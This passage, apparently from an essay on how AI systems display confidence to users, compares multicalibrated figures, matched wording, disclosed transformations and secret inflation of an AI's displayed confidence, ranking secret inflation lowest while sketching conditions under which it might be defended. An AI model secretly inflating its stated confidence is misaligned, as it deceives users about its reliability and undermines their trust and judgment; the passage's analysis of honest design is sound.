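| Wording matched to readers | Yes, if readers understand it as intended | Makes the meaning clearer | Readers who interpret the words differently |
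| Disclosed transformation | Only for people who know the rule | Lets them recover the honest estimate | People who see the figure without the rule |
| Secret inflation | No | Removes the benefit or lowers trust | Anyone who takes the figure at face value |

A multicalibrated figure is the first choice because it gives the user better information and works even if she knows how it was produced. It still needs a label when someone passes it on, because it already takes her own confidence into account. Without one, a colleague who reads that the doctor was doubtful and the AI gave 55% may count her doubt twice.

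The order of the next two designs is less certain. Matched wording is better for people who see only the display, because they can understand it without learning a rule. A disclosed transformation is more precise for people who know the rule, and they can check it against outcomes. But applying the rule correctly gives them nothing beyond the honest figure, so the designer has little reason to make everyone else learn it.

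Secretly inflating the confidence an AI displays is the hardest to defend, especially when the designer profits from the user's reliance. The case for it would be strongest if a user's bias were seriously harming other people and honest methods had already failed. The painting task met neither condition.
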